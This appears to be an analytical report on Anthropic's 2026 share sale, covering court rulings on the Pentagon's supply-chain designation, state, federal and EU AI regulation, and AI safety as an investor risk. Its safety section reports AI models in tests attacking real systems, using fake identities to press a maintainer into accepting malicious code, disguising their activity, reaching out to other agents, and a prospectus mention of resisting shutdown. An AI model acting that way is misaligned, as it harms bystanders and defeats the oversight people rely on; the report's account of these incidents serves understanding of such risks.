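On August 27, about two weeks after the press reported on the investor meetings, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrusting it, and on Hegseth's post, which accused the company of "arrogance".

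Lin also ruled that the designation broke the law it was based on. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. She added that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by all military contractors.

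The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's post, and decided to make the injunction permanent. It left the exact terms to a separate order and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts.

Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's directive exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also found that five agencies, including the SEC, had not taken final action against the company. The SEC had told its staff to remove Claude and later reviewed Anthropic's draft prospectus.

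Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agreed that courts may review national security decisions, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit took a view closer to Thayer's and upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest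 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different procurement laws, but they also reached opposite conclusions on the constitutional questions from largely the same events. Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings can stand for now. This means the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work, but the government may not enforce the wider boycott.

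Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The court had not decided on the request when the prospectus came out on October 26. It still had not decided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

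Lin's decision was still in effect on September 25. The government had also appealed her March injunction, but by the time of her August ruling both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the dispute could cost

The Pentagon's own business was small, worth at most $100 million a year under the 2025 agreement, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. In June, the Pentagon said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, so Anthropic had probably lost most of this revenue before the August meetings.

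Anthropic could lose much more revenue from contractors. For example, a manufacturer might do a tenth of its work for the Pentagon while its engineers use Claude throughout the company. Section 4713 would only require it to keep Claude out of that tenth. But the same software may go into both military and civilian products, and the manufacturer would have to prove which parts Claude had helped to write. If it decides that it's simpler to use one set of tools without Claude for everything, Anthropic loses all of the manufacturer's business.

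After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Trade associations told Lin that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work made with Claude.

Customers with no military work could also become nervous. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors raised similar concerns with Anthropic.

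Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect and it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the total effect on 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been more than a fifth of the company's February run rate of $14 billion, but only about 9% of the revenue it went on to earn in the first nine months of 2026.

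These estimates describe the worst case, and Anthropic had a reason to make them large because it needed to show serious harm to get an injunction. On March 5, four days before it sued, Amodei told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. His statement is compatible with the estimates given to the court, because he was describing the narrow effect of the Pentagon's formal letter and the estimates assumed the full boycott.

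### Whether the dispute attracted customers

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic gained from its refusal. Amodei told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Claude had risen to second place in the app store. The D.C. Circuit cited his remarks in April, along with an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove excellent marketing. But app downloads come mostly from individuals, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

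Anthropic grew too fast after February for the measures that took effect to have done severe damage. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and growth picked up again in October, the month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

This growth does not show that the dispute brought in customers, because demand for AI programming tools was rising fast anyway and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. It is also weak evidence of what the full boycott would have done, since Lin blocked it within a month. When the government told her that Anthropic was still speaking freely and had become more valuable, she answered that her injunction was the reason.

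The dispute probably cost Anthropic some government and contractor business, improved its reputation with part of the public, and had only a small net effect on 2026 revenue. The remaining danger is that a higher court revives the wider measures or the government finds new ones.

### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) cites Axios' observation that the company wrote of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" without naming Trump or his administration.

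Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) had reported part of this warning on October 3, three weeks before the filing.

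Anthropic's warning about government policy deserves more attention than most such warnings, which are routine, especially from government contractors, as Deccan Chronicle notes. The government had already acted against Anthropic twice in four months, and a federal judge had found that the first action was retaliation for the company's speech. The risk also differs from that of new laws that apply to every AI developer, since those would burden Anthropic's American competitors too.

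Companies can usually reduce political risk by keeping quiet, but Anthropic indicated in the filing that it had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Axios. Anyone who bought the shares therefore accepted that the company would probably speak out even when doing so might cost it government business.

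## Regulation of AI companies

No account of the August meetings mentions investors asking about laws that would apply to every AI developer, though they had reason to ask. On August 2, the EU had gained the power to fine developers of the most capable models. California already had a law for such models, and Congress was considering a bill that would override California's law. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Amodei asked lawmakers for rules much stricter than any of these.

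### How a rule can change what Anthropic is worth

Regulation can delay new models. For example, Amodei's own proposal for a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor would delay the successor. Such a delay is costly because Anthropic can charge a premium for its best model for only a few months.

Complying with regulation also costs money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. For Anthropic, the cost is mostly staff pay for work it would largely do anyway.

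Liability is harder to budget for. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving the maker was careless, so the cost depends on how much harm the product does.

The most drastic rules close a market to a company's models. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), a hostile analysis, describes the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced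 computing. The bill's title suggests that it concerns future systems more than today's Claude, but investors are also paying for those future systems.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

All three laws identify powerful models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in August and early December 2026 |
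|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
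| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

The American penalties are trivial for Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace, but the European ones could be large. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and the maximum European fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. Anthropic would probably face a fine of that size only for a serious breach, because it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply.

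The thresholds no longer reliably identify the most powerful models. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By that count, many of Anthropic's newest models are below the American threshold but above the European one. To cover them, a state would have to lower its threshold or measure something else.

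### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against this. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Parekh notes that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states continued to regulate AI.

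Anthropic's position on regulation was public before the August meetings. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state rules unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The same week, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmaking was far too slow for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, a requirement that went beyond Trump's latest executive order on AI.

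In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill pending when executives met investors. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. It would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but not child-safety laws (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). One national standard would be simpler for Anthropic than a growing number of state ones. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

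### After the midterms

Before the election, Republican leaders showed little interest in new rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the industry's warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Several newly elected governors promised tougher rules for data centers.

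A Democratic majority can't pass AI laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of both houses. The election's surest effect is that Republicans will find it much harder to cancel state laws without offering federal rules in return, so the states will probably remain the main source of new duties for AI companies for the next two years. Hashim thought in October that stronger state laws were imminent. A trade of federal standards for state powers is still possible, since Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote a proposal for one.

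The election result did not deter investors. Anthropic set its price range a week later and sold the shares above it. Newly elected members don't take office until January, and ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026) suggested that the company might be betting on selling before the feared crackdown began. But an early sale could protect Anthropic only from news that had not yet come out, because investors could read about the Democrats' plans before they bought.

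### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. It would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
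- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
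- An agency would set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one without matching safety and security could not go ahead.

In September, Amodei also suggested capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Thresholds also suit Anthropic's finances better, because a cap could have left the company paying, under contracts it can't cancel, for computing power it was not allowed to use.

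The power to block training is the most far-reaching of the proposals. Parekh calls it close to a licence to train, since the agency could act even without an imminent danger. An investor who worried about the government taking Fable 5 off the market in June might be surprised that Amodei wants officials to have more power. But Amodei would also require officials to follow a defined administrative process, so that they cannot act arbitrarily or in secret.

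Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered Congress a much weaker draft bill, which Politico published on October 16 while the company was circulating it on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms, as does Hashim.

| Question | Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Amodei's essay (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models? | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license |
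| When can the government stop a model? | When there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | When a model is too capable for its safeguards |
| Who decides? | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
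| What happens to state laws on frontier models? | Federal law overrides several of them | They mostly stand, and states may go further |

The draft would require the judge to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing the order.

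Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legal language and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's essay went further, saying a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also opposed any weakening of existing liability and wrote that obeying AI laws should not shield companies from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

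Congress is unlikely to adopt the plan soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Other companies were more receptive, at least to the plan's general direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleading for strict limits on the same day. But OpenAI's essay named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

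### What a 60- to 90-day wait might cost

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and the law makes it wait before using that model in research on the next one. It could still sell the new model. Its researchers could also keep working with the old one, so the next model would be late by less than the full wait:

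delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the speed-up is 1.5, work that takes 90 days with the old model would have taken 60 with the new one, so the company loses 30 days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 15 days |
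| 1.5 times as fast | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |
| Old model is useless for research | 60 days | 90 days |

The second or third row is probably the worst that Anthropic would face today. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, cites findings by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That gain built up over several generations of models, so a single new model should add less. But if AI takes over most of the research, the old model will be a poor substitute for the new one, and the delay will be nearly as long as the full wait.

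The sales lost to a delay look modest. If the next model earned 11% of revenue, in line with Fable 5's share of business spending, and customers bought nothing in its place, each day of delay would cost about $20 million at the third-quarter revenue pace. A delay of 20 to 30 days would cost roughly $400 million to $600 million, less than 1% of a year's revenue.

Losing its lead could cost Anthropic more. If only Anthropic had to wait, a 30-day delay would use up a third of its 90-day lead, and three delays in a row would erase it. Customers might then move to a rival's better model. If that stopped Anthropic's growth for one month, its run rate would end the month about $11 billion lower than if it had kept growing at October's rate, and the company would lose more than $900 million a month in revenue until it caught up.

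A law that bound every American AI lab would leave their ranking much the same, so a leading company would prefer it to a voluntary commitment that bound only itself. Chinese developers might still gain ground. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so delaying each new model by 30 days would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead each time.

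Anthropic has already accepted a comparable delay. It put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted at the same time causes a much smaller delay, about five days with a speed-up of 1.5.

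The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, though other news may have moved them. The brokerage Wedbush expected no material near-term change to Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the regulated companies instead of the public, often by keeping out competitors. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic had always argued for well-considered rules, even when critics accused it of hype or capture (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

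Sacks's most specific complaint is about the October draft, which treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price falls as chips improve. This estimate assumes about seven million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at $2 an hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip.

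Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue at small companies. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. An exemption like California's for developers with revenue below $500 million would remove most of this problem, because no company above that threshold would spend more than 1%.

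However, Sacks exaggerates the gap. He said the leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold. According to Kaplan, some frontier Claude models used less than a tenth of the operations Sacks cited. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks could therefore exempt Anthropic.

The November plan fits the charge less well than the October draft did. A company that wanted to use regulation against smaller rivals would be unlikely to ask for a waiting period that binds whichever company has the strongest model, or for officials who could stop its own training runs. It would also want protection from state laws and lawsuits, which Amodei now rejects. The October draft did offer protection from the states, but it protected Anthropic mainly from the government. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz as writing that Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than it worried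 about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

Anthropic could gain most from regulation of open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't repair the safeguards or take the model back. A rule that blocked capable models without strong safeguards would therefore be hardest on the open-weight developers whose low prices threaten Anthropic's margins. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in where an agency sets the thresholds, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

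Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei from the other side. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. His objection applies better to the September essay, which relied partly on voluntary action, than to a law enforced by an independent agency. Whom such a law served would still depend on its details, and a company that helps write them should expect suspicion.

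### What the prospectus discloses

Besides its warnings about selective regulation and less regulated competitors, Anthropic made two statements in the prospectus that bear directly on Amodei's proposals.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators but said that its other ideas for pacing AI needed to apply across the industry. A month later, it delayed its next model and adopted the 14-day wait before other companies had agreed to do the same. Buyers who relied on the prospectus may have expected fewer voluntary limits than Anthropic adopted, although the company describes these steps as experiments and not permanent commitments.

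The second concerns the business plan. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its models do a growing share of the work of building better models, and Anthropic will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Amodei's waiting period would slow this process. How much this would hurt shareholders depends on whether the same law also slows OpenAI and Google.

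## AI safety as a business risk

Three public warnings about AI safety appeared in the two weeks before the Journal reported on the investor meetings on August 10. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter seeking ways to slow AI development. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to deceive real people and attack their software. No account of the August meetings mentions a question about any of these warnings.

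Investors could have worried that a model would cause serious harm, that safety measures would delay or limit Anthropic's products, or that the company would put its mission ahead of profit. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A company that tests its models for longer is less likely to cause an accident but has less time to sell each model before competitors match it.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

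In late July, AISI gave seven AI models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do. Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration.

In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

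| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

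The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led Mythos 5 to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. In August, AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real.

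Investors could therefore read about the incident before or during the meetings, but the fuller explanation came later. On October 23, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which researchers replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it harder to excuse the conduct as a misunderstanding. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes a situation is real.

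Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It confirms that the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine runs, and notes that the safeguards used on general-release models such as Fable 5 were off. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

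### Earlier break-ins during tests

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 began with a technical mistake. An outside company had built hacking tests that told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude was connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems.

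The search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing material for the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no other case as serious.

The prospectus describes one of the four incidents in some detail. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

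These cases are weaker evidence about Claude's character than the AISI test, because the models had been told that nothing was real, but they are better evidence about Anthropic's controls. The company gave the public an incomplete count on July 30 and learned of the fourth case only because it was gathering records for an outsider. Investors who met executives in early August could not have known about that case.

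### What an accident could cost shareholders

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The possible causes it lists include weapons made with a model's help and systems that act without human control. These warnings became public in late September, when Reuters saw a copy of the prospectus. *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the document mentioned "self-preserving behaviors", such as a model resisting shutdown.

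Insurance would cover only part of the losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic says the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

If a court held Anthropic liable for $200 billion of damage and its insurers paid $5 billion, Anthropic could pay the remaining $195 billion from the roughly $211 billion in cash and investments it had after the IPO. But that would leave about $16 billion to meet compute commitments of $70.7 billion over a year, just as customers were deciding whether to stay. Mills notes that missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements and make its debts due early.

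Even a small chance of such an accident matters to the value of a growing company, because most of its expected profit lies far in the future. A standard formula for a business with steadily growing profit can include that chance:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate + yearly chance of ruin)

If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect profit to grow 5% a year, the business is worth 20 times next year's profit. A 1% chance of ruin each year lowers that value by 17%, to 16.7 times profit, and a 2% chance lowers it by 29%. Nobody knows Anthropic's actual chance of ruin, and the growth rate here is only an example, but a risk that most people would call remote could still lower the share price substantially.

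For someone choosing between investments, the accidents that matter most are those that would ruin a company without destroying the stock market. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but an investor who believed him would have no reason to prefer other shares, since extinction would make those worthless too. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle extinction in a prospectus.

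Buying a competitor's shares gives limited protection against AI safety risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. If a model reaches a threshold before that protection is ready, the policy implies that the company should wait.

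Anthropic never promised to pause as firmly as many people believed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that the original pause was "implicit" and that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. A longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

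Later versions of the policy were looser. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades AI developers on risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Critics cited in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuse Anthropic of quietly dropping commitments to plan for pauses and to define the next level of safeguards before training models that need the current one. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again, dropping its promise to halt training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind and putting more weight on published risk reports and outside review.

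Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. This may be true, but then the policy restrains the company least when competition is strongest. The change left shareholders with less risk of a sudden self-imposed halt but more risk of an accident.

One of the thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could let models improve faster than people can test them. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it has happened, and that flaws in one model could pass to its successors.

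On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. The threshold counts expected as well as observed speed-ups, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR had published its finding that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So the failure that the prospectus describes as possible may already have happened on a small scale. METR's evidence is hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

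Meeting the threshold calls for closer assessment of the risks, stronger safeguards and more detailed public reporting on both, but not an automatic halt. Anthropic kept selling its models, and its shares began trading nine days after the announcement. The company described the delay to its next model at the end of November as an experiment.

### What holding back costs

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it may delay a model, restrict it or never release it if tests show it needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The cost depends mainly on how soon competitors catch up. In December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for open-weight models. If a competitor matches a new model 93 days after Anthropic finishes it, a 60-day hold leaves Anthropic only 33 days to charge for something nobody else has.

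A company can reduce the cost by using an unreleased model for its own research. But Anthropic describes internal use as a danger too. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developers intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. According to Nolan, the company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

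Axios described employees' view of this dilemma on November 24, five days after trading began, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

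If the report is right, some of Anthropic's spending on its newest models might earn nothing for a long time. The phrase "many employees" is vague, and staff who fear a model are more likely to talk to a reporter than staff who don't. But Anthropic did not deny that it might hold models back, and it delayed the next one within a week.

### Calls to slow down

The July 28 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to stop immediately. The letter mattered to investors mainly because the signatories included AI industry staff who wanted the industry to be able to slow down, and Anthropic depends on a small number of researchers whom any competitor would hire.

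In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor. The same month, Amodei called for a slowdown. Ortutay reports that he warned that in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct enough agents to take control of the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

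It was unusual for Anthropic's chief executive to ask the industry to slow down weeks before a share sale, but the request had little immediate cost for the company because its competitors would have to slow down too. The delay Anthropic adopted alone in November was more expensive, so it is better evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety.

### The mission in law

Anthropic must balance profit against the public purpose in its certificate of incorporation, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

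No company of this kind had been listed at close to this size. The next largest on the US market, the software maker Veeva Systems, was worth about $40 billion. Courts have therefore rarely had to decide what balancing means when hundreds of billions of dollars depend on it.

Delaware's statute gives directors broad discretion. It protects a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision unless no reasonable person would have approved it. The board could therefore lawfully withhold a profitable model on safety grounds or release one that some of its own researchers feared. Shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the public benefit, even though they are meant to receive it.

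Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion. They could withhold a dangerous product to avoid lawsuits or damage to the brand, and a court would rarely interfere. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation matters most when withholding a product would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

### Who could hold back a profitable model

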